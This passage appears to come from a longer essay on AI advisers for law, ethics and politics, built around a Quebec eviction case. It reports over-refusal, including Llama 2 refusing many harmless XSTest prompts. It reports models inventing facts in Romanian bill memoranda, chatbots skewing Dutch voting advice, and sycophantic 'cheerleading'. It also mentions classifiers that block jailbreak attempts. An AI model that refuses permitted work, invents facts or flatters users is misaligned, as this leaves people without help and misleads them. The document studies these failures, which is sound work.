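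Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that the proposal misunderstands human psychology by assuming that each person has a fairly stable set of values, which the adviser can record and apply. They cite evidence that people partly construct their values as they go along, and that moral judgements depend on how someone describes the situation, on recent experience and on the available options. The landlord may give one answer the morning after a missed payment and another after meeting the tenant's children. Liu and colleagues think there is no bias-free moment when she could enter her true values.

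They also expect people to accept advice that suits them and reject the rest, as research on political beliefs suggests. If the adviser learned from which suggestions the landlord accepted, it could gradually become what they call a "self-reinforcing cheerleading" device. Even the choice of adviser can settle the answer. They recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest, he already has a fair idea what the priest will say.

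The first objection is important but may have an answer. The landlord may have changed her mind because meeting the children taught her something. The adviser could keep both of her answers, show her the difference and ask which she stands by. The second objection is harder to answer, and it shows another difference from law. A landlord who accepts only the legal advice she likes will eventually face a judge who disagrees, but she may never discover her mistake if she treats moral advice the same way.

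Liu and colleagues suggest that a narrower adviser, for doctors facing ethical dilemmas, would be more realistic. Medicine has trained clinical ethicists, large amounts of patient data, and four widely taught principles. The Andersons started with medicine for much the same reasons. Liu and colleagues also suggest that such an adviser could learn from past ethics consultations, but then its advice could only be as good as those consultations. They doubt, for example, that a policing adviser could learn from past police work how officers should treat Black citizens. They also warn about IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments by a single criterion, disease-free survival, and could not take account of what individual patients valued. A narrower field would make it easier to give the adviser the knowledge it needs, but would do little to change how people respond to its advice, since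 doctors are as prone as anyone else to prefer advice that suits them.

### How can anyone test moral advice?

One popular way to evaluate moral advice is to ask people what they think of it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with answers from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

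This is a striking result for a model that newer ones have long overtaken, and it suggests that many people would find such advice useful. But the raters had no answer key, so their ratings show how good the advice seemed to them, which is why the word "perceived" in the title matters. Clear, warm and confident writing probably raises such ratings whether or not the advice is right. If people also prefer advice that agrees with them, as Liu and colleagues argue, an adviser could score well by telling landlords they are being reasonable.

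JusticeBot's satisfaction survey had a similar weakness, but legal advice can also be checked against the tribunal's decisions. To test advice about the ethics of the eviction, a tester could at least show it to both landlords and tenants. If only the landlords like it, that is a reason to look at it again. Approval from both groups would be better evidence, though it wouldn't prove that the advice is correct.

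Another method is to grade the reasoning instead of the conclusion, as MoReBench does. The grades depend on the experts who list what good reasoning should cover. An adviser could also earn credit for mentioning the children's schooling without giving it any weight.

Both methods usually present the model with an obvious moral dilemma, but real users often don't. The landlord may write, "Please draft a notice ending the lease. She's been late seven times, always with some story about her employer, and I want this done before the school term ends." The landlord hasn't asked a moral question, but she has mentioned two facts that bear on one. A good human adviser would notice them, using the skill that Graff emphasises.

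*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025) compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the usual kind of moral scenario, in which nearly every detail is relevant, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. On new scenarios that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several of the models did significantly worse than people. Models released since then may have improved, but the reversal shows how much a result can depend on whether the person who wrote the question has already picked out the relevant facts, as the coders did for HYPO and the Andersons did for MedEthEx.

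An adviser can also raise moral concerns too often. If it adds a paragraph about compassion to every notice, landlords will stop reading that paragraph, even when it matters. A fair test would include requests that raise no moral issue worth mentioning and count the false alarms. It should also check whether the adviser asks for missing information, such as whether the family has anywhere else to go.

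Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting Kilov and colleagues' approach to test whether AI systems can identify legally relevant facts. A tester could use a letter like the landlord's to test whether the adviser spots both the legally and the morally relevant facts. Housing lawyers would list the facts that matter legally, and a mixed group of people would list those that matter morally. Comparing the adviser's results on the two lists before and after its legal training would give some idea of whether learning to spot the legal facts had also helped it spot the moral ones.

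## Can such an adviser answer political questions?

The landlord can decide for herself whether to evict her tenant, but a rent cap would bind the whole province, including people who have heard all the arguments for it and still reject them.

A vote in the legislature gives those people a reason to comply even though they disagree. They had a say in electing the legislators, they can campaign against the cap, and a later legislature can repeal it. The vote has legitimacy even if the cap is a mistake, much as a court's order binds a party who should have won. A correct answer can also lack legitimacy. Suppose an AI adviser worked out the best cap and an official imposed it on that advice alone. A landlord who lost money could accept that the adviser is usually right and still ask who had authorised the adviser or the official to decide. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority*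 (2008), puts this objection to rule by experts as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Some philosophers reply that good results are what justify political power, in which case a reliable enough adviser would have some claim to obedience. But people would first have to agree on what a good result is, and much of their disagreement over rent caps is about this.

An adviser leaves the decision to someone else, which answers Estlund's objection as long as that person really decides. If a minister adopts every recommendation unread, the adviser is in effect governing without having been elected.

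### What the rent-cap question contains

"Should the province cap rents?" combines at least four questions, and an adviser trained in law could help much more with some of them than with others.

The adviser could help most by explaining what the law already allows. Quebec tenants can refuse a rent increase, and the tribunal may then set the rent, so the adviser could explain what a rent cap would add. It could also find wording in a draft that would cause trouble later, such as an exception for "major" repairs.

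Predicting the effects of a rent cap is mainly a job for economists. In 1994, San Francisco extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, found that tenants in these buildings became more likely to stay in their homes. But the landlords cut the supply of rental housing in the buildings by 15%, for example by selling to people who wanted to live there, and this probably pushed up rents across the city. A legal adviser could not have estimated the 15%, but it could have listed the ways landlords could lawfully stop renting out their homes, so legislators would have known where to expect losses of rental housing.

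People could accept these findings and still disagree about the cap, because it helped those who already had a flat and probably hurt those who looked for one later. Someone has to decide whose interests count for more. An adviser could report how past legislation has treated the two groups, but that does not establish how the province should treat them now.

The last question is whether the province, each city, or the voters in a referendum should decide. An adviser can look up who has that power now, but whether they ought to have it is another political question.

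On a political question, an adviser could inform people about the law and the likely effects, set out the competing positions, mediate between people who hold them, or recommend an answer. Researchers and regulators have tested language models in versions of all four roles, though none of the systems described below began as a legal adviser.

### Informing: the reasons behind Romanian bills

A bill is a natural next step for a legal adviser because it is a legal text with political reasons behind it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested whether language models could supply those reasons. They collected 15 Romanian legislative proposals on subjects such as labour and criminal law, each with the official memorandum that explains it. They gave six models a description of each bill's legal changes, without the memorandum, and asked them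 to write the most likely memorandum in Romanian. Each model did this five times per bill, for a total of 450 texts.

Another language model then compared each text with the real memorandum. It gave marks from 1 to 5 for how many of the official arguments the text covered, how well its facts matched, and how close it was overall.

| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
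| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

These marks are probably generous. The judging model never gave less than 3, and it tended to give longer texts higher marks. The top three models wrote at least about twice as much as the others, so length may explain part of the gap. Lucau and Voicu also calculated nine automatic measures of similarity. The number of words a text shared with the memorandum correlated moderately with the judge's marks, but a comparison of embeddings did not correlate with them.

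The differences between bills are more useful to someone planning an adviser. The models did best on bills that followed a familiar pattern, such as those putting a European Union directive into national law, averaging 4.53 for closeness. They did worst on bills that came out of particular local politics, such as a proposal to earmark money for one religious institution, which averaged 3.93. For bills like this, the models lacked information about the real reasons, so they generated plausible ones from general templates.

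Claude Haiku 4.5 had the widest gap between the quality of its arguments and the accuracy of its facts. It often found the right type of argument and then supported it with a wrong date or an article number that does not exist. A busy parliamentary assistant would need to know the subject to notice these errors, because the structure was competent and the terminology correct.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main risk for legislators is this ignorance of context rather than a stable ideological bias. Their evidence that models invent reasons for a bill is fairly good for a study of 15 bills. But they did not measure ideological lean in the 450 texts, so they can't show that bias is the smaller risk. A model could also slant the reasons it invents.

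Their standard is also limited as a test of advice, because a memorandum makes the case for a bill. A model that reproduces it perfectly has repeated the government's or the sponsor's argument, but a legislator also needs to hear what opponents would say and what the memorandum leaves out. Posner had a similar worry about models that learn law from the "official story" in published opinions.

### Setting out the positions

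Researchers first looked for political bias mostly by giving language models the political quizzes that people take online. Lucau and Voicu summarise several of these studies. One gave eleven quizzes to 24 models, most of which came out left of centre. Another tested 43 models on the 2024 American presidential race and found that 76% leaned towards the Democrats. In 2025, the testing company Promptfoo put 2,500 political statements to leading models and placed them all left of centre. Another study found that a model's position could shift with the language of the question.

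Few users ask an adviser to fill in a political questionnaire. A model may pick "agree" when it has to choose and still summarize the arguments about rent caps fairly, or it may refuse to take sides and write a slanted summary. Developers have therefore begun to test models on requests like those users actually make.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested AI models with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. For example, one request might be for an essay arguing that rent caps protect tenants and the other for an essay arguing that they harm tenants. A grading model checked whether the two replies were equally thorough and helpful. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The grader was a Claude model, so independent researchers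 should repeat the test before anyone relies on small differences between companies' models.

Anthropic also measured how often a reply acknowledged the other side's arguments. These scores were much lower, at 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can treat both sides equally by writing a persuasive one-sided essay for each. This seems fair to a researcher who reads both essays, but the landlord will read only the one she asked for.

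For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily loaded. It checked its models' answers for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and escalating a user's charged language. The models did well on neutral questions and less well on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so we can't infer much from this estimate about the ones that do.

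Both companies were evaluating their own products. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived most of the models as leaning left. This is a useful check because it does not depend on a company's own grader. However, it measures how a reply seems to Americans, and a reply can seem slanted because it contains an unwelcome fact.

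Neutrality is hard to measure by any method because political answers often mix questions of fact with questions of value. Suppose an adviser gives equal space to the claims that rent control reduces the supply of rental flats and that it doesn't. If most of the good evidence supports the first claim, equal space misleads the reader about the evidence. But if the adviser gives the first claim more space, supporters of rent control may call it biased. Equal treatment makes more sense for the question of whose interests should count for more, but a single paragraph of an answer often deals with both that question and the factual one.

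Someone also has to choose which positions to include. A test built from opposing pairs suits a country with two large parties, but a person could want a rent cap that lapses when a tenant leaves, a subsidy for poor tenants, or simply more building. The middle of the debate also differs between Montreal and Texas. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*, argue that complete neutrality is impossible and not always desirable, but that some systems can still be more neutral than others. This seems right, so the operator of a political adviser should publish which positions it includes and how it treats disputed facts, so that users can object to particular choices.

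### Mediating between people who disagree

An adviser could also help people find a statement they can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised free and reasoned discussion in democracy. More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part, usually in small groups, and discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

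The procedure went like this:

1. Each member of the group wrote down an opinion in private.
2. A language model used these opinions to draft several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system held a simulated election among them.
4. The members read and rated the leading statements, then wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revised the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members voted again.

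In one experiment, a member of the public acted as mediator and wrote statements from the same opinions as the machine. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

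The human mediators were not professionals, so 56% is a modest advantage over amateurs. A trained mediator might have done better, but there aren't nearly enough of them for every housing dispute or town meeting. A cheap system that does slightly better than an ordinary volunteer could still be valuable.

One objection is that the participants never talked to each other. They sent their views to a machine and received a summary, so they did not have to answer an opponent or hear how a policy had affected someone's life. People who support deliberation often care about this exchange as well as the agreement. Another worry is that a system designed to win approval will produce vague wording that hides the dispute. The ratings for clarity and information are some evidence against this, and the revised statements included dissenting views. But the system did not check facts, so a group could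 agree on a statement that is based on a factual mistake.

The main limit here is that some political disputes are conflicts of interest. A landlord and a tenant may understand each other and still want different rents. They might both endorse "rents should be fair and landlords should be able to cover their costs", but that would not help the legislature set a number. Even if five people agree on a number, they have no authority to impose it on the rest of the province. Their statement can inform a legislature, but whoever chooses the question and the participants will have influenced what it says.

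Mediation has a built-in test that moral advice usually lacks. The participants can say whether a statement represents them. Their approval does not prove that the statement is wise, but it is direct evidence that the mediator did its job, and developers can collect it without deciding whether rent caps are a good idea.

### Recommending a party

The Netherlands has a form of political advice that is narrow enough to check. Before an election, the voting aid StemWijzer asks people about thirty policy statements and compares their answers with positions the parties supplied. The people who run it choose the statements, but every voter gets the same ones and can see how each party answered.

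The Dutch data protection authority compared four well-known chatbots with StemWijzer and a similar aid, Kieskompas, shortly before the election of 29 October 2025. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. The University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025) adds that four other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. D66, which the chatbots also rarely put first, won the most votes.

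The chatbots failed at a fairly simple task. They had to say only which party matched the views a user had given, not which would govern best. The authority did not think anyone had built in the bias deliberately. TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* quotes its view that the faults are "a consequence of the way AI chatbots operate". PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had come first and second in the previous election, so one possible explanation is that the models had been trained on more text about them.

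Newer models may do better. A developer could also connect a chatbot to a voting aid, so that the chatbot explains the statements and the aid calculates the match. The voter could then discuss the statements in plain language and get a result that others can check. Legal assistants that look up a statute before they answer divide the work in a similar way.

Mistakes in voting advice also add up in a way that most legal mistakes do not. An adviser that nudges many voters towards the same party can change who governs people who never used it, whereas misleading advice about the landlord's lease mostly harms her and her tenant. This is one reason some legal systems place special limits on election-related AI.

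A policy recommendation raises a milder form of the same problem for a minister. An adviser asked about rent caps could make its recommendation conditional. It could recommend a cap that lapses between tenancies if the priority is to protect current tenants, and new building if the priority is to help people still looking for a flat. The adviser has then done much of the useful work, and the minister has to state a priority in public and answer for it.

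### Who gains from better advice

People already get political advice from sources with serious faults. Lucau and Voicu point out that legislators have little time and depend on staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks. Some of these advisers have a stake in the answer. A landlords' association may be able to pay a lawyer to read a 200-page housing bill overnight, while a tenants' group has to wait until a volunteer has time to read it.

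A language model could narrow that gap. It could summarise the bill for the tenants' group, explain which clauses change current law, and draft questions for the committee. The Romanian results suggest models are already useful for standard legislation, where the reasons follow a familiar pattern. This help could matter more to an independent legislator with one assistant, or to someone who wants to write to her representative and doesn't know which level of government sets the rules on rent.

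The people with the most to gain from such an adviser are also the least able to catch its errors. A ministry's lawyer would notice an invented article number, but a tenants' group might base its whole submission on it. This is a good reason to start with tasks whose results users can check, such as summaries that quote the original clause, but not to withhold the adviser from people who would otherwise have no expert help.

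The ability to persuade is more dangerous. Lucau and Voicu cite an experiment with over 19,000 participants in which seven leading models changed people's views more than real campaign advertisements did. An adviser that explains a bill well can presumably also persuade people to support it, and a user may not be able to tell which it is doing. A human adviser at least has a record and known loyalties, but Lucau and Voicu note that a politician cannot inspect the training that shaped a model's advice.

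### Diella, the minister for procurement

Supporters of AI in government also hope it will resist corruption. The Albanian government made this argument when it gave a cabinet title to Diella, an assistant on the country's online portal for public services.

Diella began work in January 2025, helping people find and use services on the portal. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* repeats the government's figures of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents bearing the assistant's digital seal up to that September. Then the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his cabinet. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that the bot would manage and award all public tenders, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". He argued, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025),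 that Diella has no personal interests and no cousins.

The argument has some force. Officials who rig tenders usually do it for people they know or who pay them, and a standard procedure leaves them less room for favouritism. Procurement is also a more sensible second field than most of politics, because it has written rules, bids that others can compare, and losing bidders with a strong reason to look for mistakes. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* points out that Diella's new job did not involve proposing policy, unlike the roles planned for earlier political avatars.

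A record of helping people with forms is no evidence that a system can judge bids for a motorway. The government gave Diella a bigger title and announced wider duties without showing that the system could perform them. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Diella had no staff, budget or building of its own, and nobody had said who would be legally responsible for its decisions.

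A year later, Diella's part in public tenders was still unclear. El País describes an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in which the head of Albania's procurement agency said that the project was "still in development". Officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications, so it seems unlikely that Diella had been awarding tenders. Its original job had grown in the meantime, and by November 2026 people could use voice commands to obtain 19 public services through it, according to Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama*.

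Prosecutors were by then investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. They suspect its managers of rigging tenders in exchange for bribes, and have charged its director. El País reports no sign that anyone used Diella for this, and the courts have not yet ruled on the allegations. But the case exposes a gap in Rama's argument, because the people who write Diella's instructions, choose its data and maintain its servers have cousins even if Diella does not.

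Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mention the virtual minister, Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* reports that the court regards Diella as a platform for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. In the court's view, AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers, and responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law has given the power.

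Legally, then, Diella never became a minister. The court rejected the case largely because the decrees did not lay down general rules of the kind it can review, so it did not have to decide how an AI system might lawfully take part in awarding a contract. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The decrees make the prime minister responsible for setting up and running Diella, but a company that loses a tender would still need to know which official answers for that decision.

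Rama announced a second assistant, Gjoni, on 17 November 2026, to work with Diella on procurement. The tasks he described are more modest than those of the year before. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so that companies no longer had to collect paperwork for every bid. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama says that anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it by hand. If the government keeps that promise, a losing bidder can look for any mistake and take it to a person with the power to correct it.

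## What should be shown before an adviser's field is widened?

An operator can widen an adviser's duties just by deleting a line from its instructions, with no more evidence than the Albanian government had when it promoted Diella. This extends what the adviser is permitted to do, and the operator needs some rule for how far to extend it.

### Stopping where ethicists disagree

Anderson and Anderson would use consensus among ethicists as the boundary. They think we should probably not let machines act where ethicists disagree about the right way to behave, even if some people would like to use machines there. They believe this boundary is easy to find, because we only have to see where ethicists agree, and they expect it to move as ethicists resolve questions that are now contentious.

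It may be harder to find than they suggest, as the ethicists' disagreements over refusals of treatment in the GenEth test showed.

People can also agree and be wrong. The Andersons point out that almost everyone now accepts that slavery is wrong, to show that moral disputes can end in agreement. But the example also counts against their rule. Where the recognised moral experts accepted slavery, the rule would have let a machine advise a slaveholder on the assumption that slavery was acceptable, and would have required it to give no advice on the question once abolitionists had made it contentious.

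One improvement would be to ask whose views count toward the consensus. Enslaved people never agreed to slavery, and nobody counted their views. For the tenancy adviser, agreement among ethicists and landlords should carry little weight if most tenants object and nobody has answered their objections.

Under the rule, the adviser would also withhold advice where people most want it. The landlord with the late-paying tenant asks because her case is difficult, and ethicists may well disagree about it.

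But the Andersons' rule is about how a machine behaves, and an adviser behaves by replying. Ethicists who disagree about the eviction might still agree that the adviser should mention an order to pay on time and ask whether the family has anywhere else to go. The rule seems best read as forbidding a verdict on a contested question while still allowing useful help. To apply it, an operator would ask experts which replies are acceptable as well as which answers are right.

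### Which questions would legal experts let a model answer?

In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) studied how an AI should reply to legal questions. In August 2023 they held seven online workshops with 20 lawyers, legal academics and law students, nearly all in the United States. They used 33 realistic questions on subjects such as housing, employment and divorce, collected from a Reddit forum and one team member's legal practice. Each participant saw 20 questions, picked two to four, chose a suitable type of reply for each and noted the reasons. Each group then discussed its choices for about half an hour.

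The researchers offered seven types of reply:

1. a content warning
2. a refusal
3. a refusal with some sympathy
4. relevant information without an opinion
5. help with working through the question
6. help with working through the possible outcomes
7. a recommended action

Nobody chose the content warning and few chose the recommended action. Most choices fell in the middle of the list. Experts who used AI more often were more willing to accept detailed, personal replies.

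From the experts' reasons, Cheong and colleagues drew up 25 dimensions in four groups. The last column applies them to our landlord.

| Group | Examples of dimensions | The landlord's case |
|---|---|---|
| User | Location, legal knowledge, resources, intent, reliability of the account | Is she in Quebec? Does she want the rent on time, or the flat back? |
| Query | Existing contracts, stakes, other people involved, area of law, information or opinion | What does the lease say about payment? |
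| AI capability | Accuracy, awareness of context, confidentiality, accountability, bias | Could the tenant's lawyer obtain the conversation? |
| Impact | Effects on the user and on others | Where would the family go? |

Only a few of these dimensions concern the topic of the question. The same question about ending a lease might deserve a full reply if a housing lawyer asks it and a more cautious one if the person asking seems to want revenge.

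Most of the experts were happy for a model to give legal information but had reservations about legal opinions. Cheong and colleagues explain the difference through the four steps of legal reasoning. Identifying the issue and finding the rule produce information, while applying the rule to someone's facts and stating a conclusion produce an opinion. The experts also counted predictions, cost-benefit analysis and recommended steps as opinion. JusticeBot mostly gives information, because it leaves the landlord to decide whether the tenant is "frequently" late.

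The experts would let language models find rules but restrict them from applying those rules, although later tests found that the models are better at applying a rule than at finding it. The restriction makes more sense as a rule about responsibility than about reliability. A client can sue a careless lawyer, and the lawyer has to keep the client's secrets, but conversations with a chatbot usually have no such protection.

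The study has other limits. The experts agreed much less about the right reply than about what to consider, and some opposed any use of models for legal questions. Cheong and colleagues did not work out how each dimension should change a reply. They also did not ask clients, whose views may differ. Lawyers earn their living by selling legal advice, so a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might reasonably disagree with them about when a model should give it.

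### Leaving moral judgement to people

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a boundary based on whether people can check the reasoning. Its author defines wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition. Intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has one component that suggests promising moves but can't explain them, and another that searches through what could happen next. The author worries about a period when AI systems have better intuitions than people, but we still lack good grounds for trusting them.

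The essay recommends building AI systems that reason in steps people can check, and leaving the overall moral judgement to people. It contrasts a "Peter Singer AI", which works out what follows from widely shared moral intuitions, with a "Dalai Lama AI", whose insights may be wise but are hard to verify. The author would reconsider this recommendation once people have good reason to trust the systems.

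The Singer version might tell the landlord that nobody should impose a great harm to avoid a small one, that losing a home during the school year is a great harm, and that getting the rent a few days late does her little harm, so she should wait. She can reject any of these premises. For example, she might reject the third because a late payment could make her miss a mortgage payment.

But the adviser could equally have started from the shared intuition that people should keep their promises. The tenant promised to pay on the first of the month, so that argument would favour the landlord. Each argument is easy to check, but the adviser has already made a moral judgement by choosing between them. It should at least show her both. The essay also requires AI systems to report their reasoning truthfully, and Posner's objection about stated reasons suggests that a neat argument may not be what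 produced the answer.

One argument against withholding moral advice is that a refusal can send people to an adviser with less information about their situation. If the tribunal's adviser refuses to discuss whether the eviction is wrong, the landlord can ask a general chatbot. It will probably answer, perhaps without taking into account that a Quebec judge can order punctual payment. In law, Cheong and colleagues note, critics have long complained that the rules against unlicensed practice make affordable help harder to get.

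An adviser with some faults may still be better than the alternative, so an operator should compare it with whatever its users would turn to instead. This argument is weaker for a tribunal, which has to stay impartial, but it still gives the tribunal a reason to refer people somewhere useful.

### How does an operator enforce a boundary?

The easiest way to keep an adviser within its field is to give the model an instruction before every conversation, such as "answer only questions about Quebec tenancy law". The model will usually follow it, but may stop doing so in a long conversation or when a user persists. Many operators therefore add a classifier, a separate model that scores each message or draft reply and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. The system can then refuse to answer or refer the user to a person. A referral only helps if someone answers, so the operator should count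 how many users reach a housing clinic or a lawyer.

With any of these methods, the system can let through a question it should have stopped or refuse one it should have answered. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) measures wrongful refusals with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, a model from 2023, fully refused 38% of them with its standard instructions and 14% without them. Newer models have probably improved, but this gap shows that a few sentences of instructions can make a large difference.

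Classifiers can work very well on a narrow subject. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system built mainly to block help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points. However, few ordinary conversations come near chemical weapons, so similar results may be harder to get for moral questions, which come close to the surface in almost every conversation about an eviction.

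Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages to the tenancy adviser ask for moral or political advice, and a classifier blocks 95% of these and wrongly blocks 3% of the rest. It blocks 190 of the 200 and misses 10, but it also blocks 294 ordinary legal questions. About 60% of the messages it blocks are therefore ones the adviser was supposed to answer. Raising the classifier's threshold would block fewer legal questions, but it would also let through more requests for moral or political advice.

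Questions that mix fields are harder to filter. The landlord's original message asked about the law, the ethics of the eviction and rent caps. A filter that blocks the whole message denies her the legal answer, and one that passes it lets the adviser answer all three parts. The system could split that message into three, but it can't split "Should I file now or wait until school finishes?", because the decision is both legal and moral.

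Restricting the type of reply may work better than restricting the topic. Cheong and colleagues reproduce guidance for court staff in Texas, who may explain how to file a small claim but may not say whether it would be better than an ordinary civil action. A topic filter would treat these questions alike because both are about small claims. Similarly, the tenancy adviser could tell the landlord about any deadline for filing, mention that waiting would let the children finish the school year, and leave the choice to her.

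### Legal and contractual limits in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including some in courts and elections. The Act permits these uses but sets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Most of these requirements are not yet in force. After an amendment in July 2026, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

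The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list, although they will not be binding. A system is high-risk if its purpose is to help a judge interpret the facts or the law, or apply the law to a case. Human review of the output does not by itself change this. The category excludes tools for the parties and their lawyers, as well as chatbots on court websites that explain deadlines and documents. If our landlord lived in France, her adviser would therefore be outside this category, though the same software would be included if a judge used it to find precedents that fit the facts of her case. An AI arbitrator would usually be included too, because arbitration awards bind the parties.

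For elections, the high-risk category covers systems intended to influence how people vote. It includes an AI system that matches voters with parties, but not a fixed questionnaire with fixed scoring, which does not count as AI. This distinction seems sensible, given how badly chatbots did at such matching in the Dutch test. A chatbot that clearly declines to give voting advice, or gives only neutral facts about an election, is outside the category.

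According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a general chatbot without such safeguards may count as a voting-advice tool, though the draft guidelines do not state this clearly. The organisation expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The category would probably not cover an adviser that only explains the arguments about rent caps, but it would cover a campaign's chatbot designed to win votes for a cap in a referendum.

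Companies also set boundaries by contract. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises providers of multi-purpose systems who want to stay outside the high-risk category to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review legal guidance before it reaches consumers. A free public adviser with thousands of users would struggle to meet that condition, which is another reason for it to keep to general information.

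American states forbid unlicensed people to give legal advice, though how this applies to software is unsettled. California, for example, lets paralegals retrieve legal information but not give legal advice. Some newer laws deal with AI in health care. Illinois banned AI therapy itself in August 2025, while a California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI systems to imply falsely that they hold a health care licence.

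None of these rules would stop an adviser from telling the landlord that an eviction would be cruel, because nobody needs a licence to give moral advice. The law therefore restricts legal advice much more than moral advice, even though errors in moral advice are harder to establish. An operator that wants to be careful about moral advice will have to set most of its own limits.

### Describing the field

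To enforce a limit, the operator first has to describe the field precisely. Lance Eliot's *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* adapts a standard for self-driving cars into seven levels:

- **Level 0:** no automation
- **Level 1:** simple assistance, such as word processing
- **Level 2:** advanced assistance, such as searching in ordinary language
- **Level 3:** semi-autonomous legal reasoning
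- **Level 4:** autonomous reasoning within one legal domain
- **Level 5:** autonomous reasoning across all of law
- **Level 6:** legal reasoning beyond human ability

An adviser, as we use the word, stays below Level 4 because a person makes the decision, but the way Level 4 limits a field is useful for advisers too. The standard for cars describes a domain by conditions such as place, time of day and type of road. The tenancy adviser's domain could be "questions about late rent for a home in Quebec, under the law on a stated date, before anyone has filed a claim". If any condition isn't met, the adviser stops and refers the user elsewhere.

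Eliot warns that someone could define a subdomain so narrow that success in it would be trivial. The operator should therefore publish the share of questions that fall inside the domain. About half of JusticeBot's users chose "Other" instead of a listed problem, and its developers could not have learned this by measuring accuracy on the listed problems.

The levels also distinguish widening an adviser's field from increasing its autonomy. Its field grows if it starts to answer questions about bedbugs, while its autonomy grows if it starts to file claims without asking the landlord. If an operator makes both changes at once, it will be harder to tell which one caused a problem. No level covers ethics, so even a Level 5 system might have nothing useful to add about whether the eviction is right.

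### A gate for the tenancy adviser

Suppose the adviser handles only late rent, through a fixed menu. Each time the operator plans to widen the adviser's field, the operator first writes down the evidence it requires and the events that would make it reverse the change. The table gives one possible set of these requirements and events.

| Widening | Evidence that would justify it | What would reverse it |
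|---|---|---|
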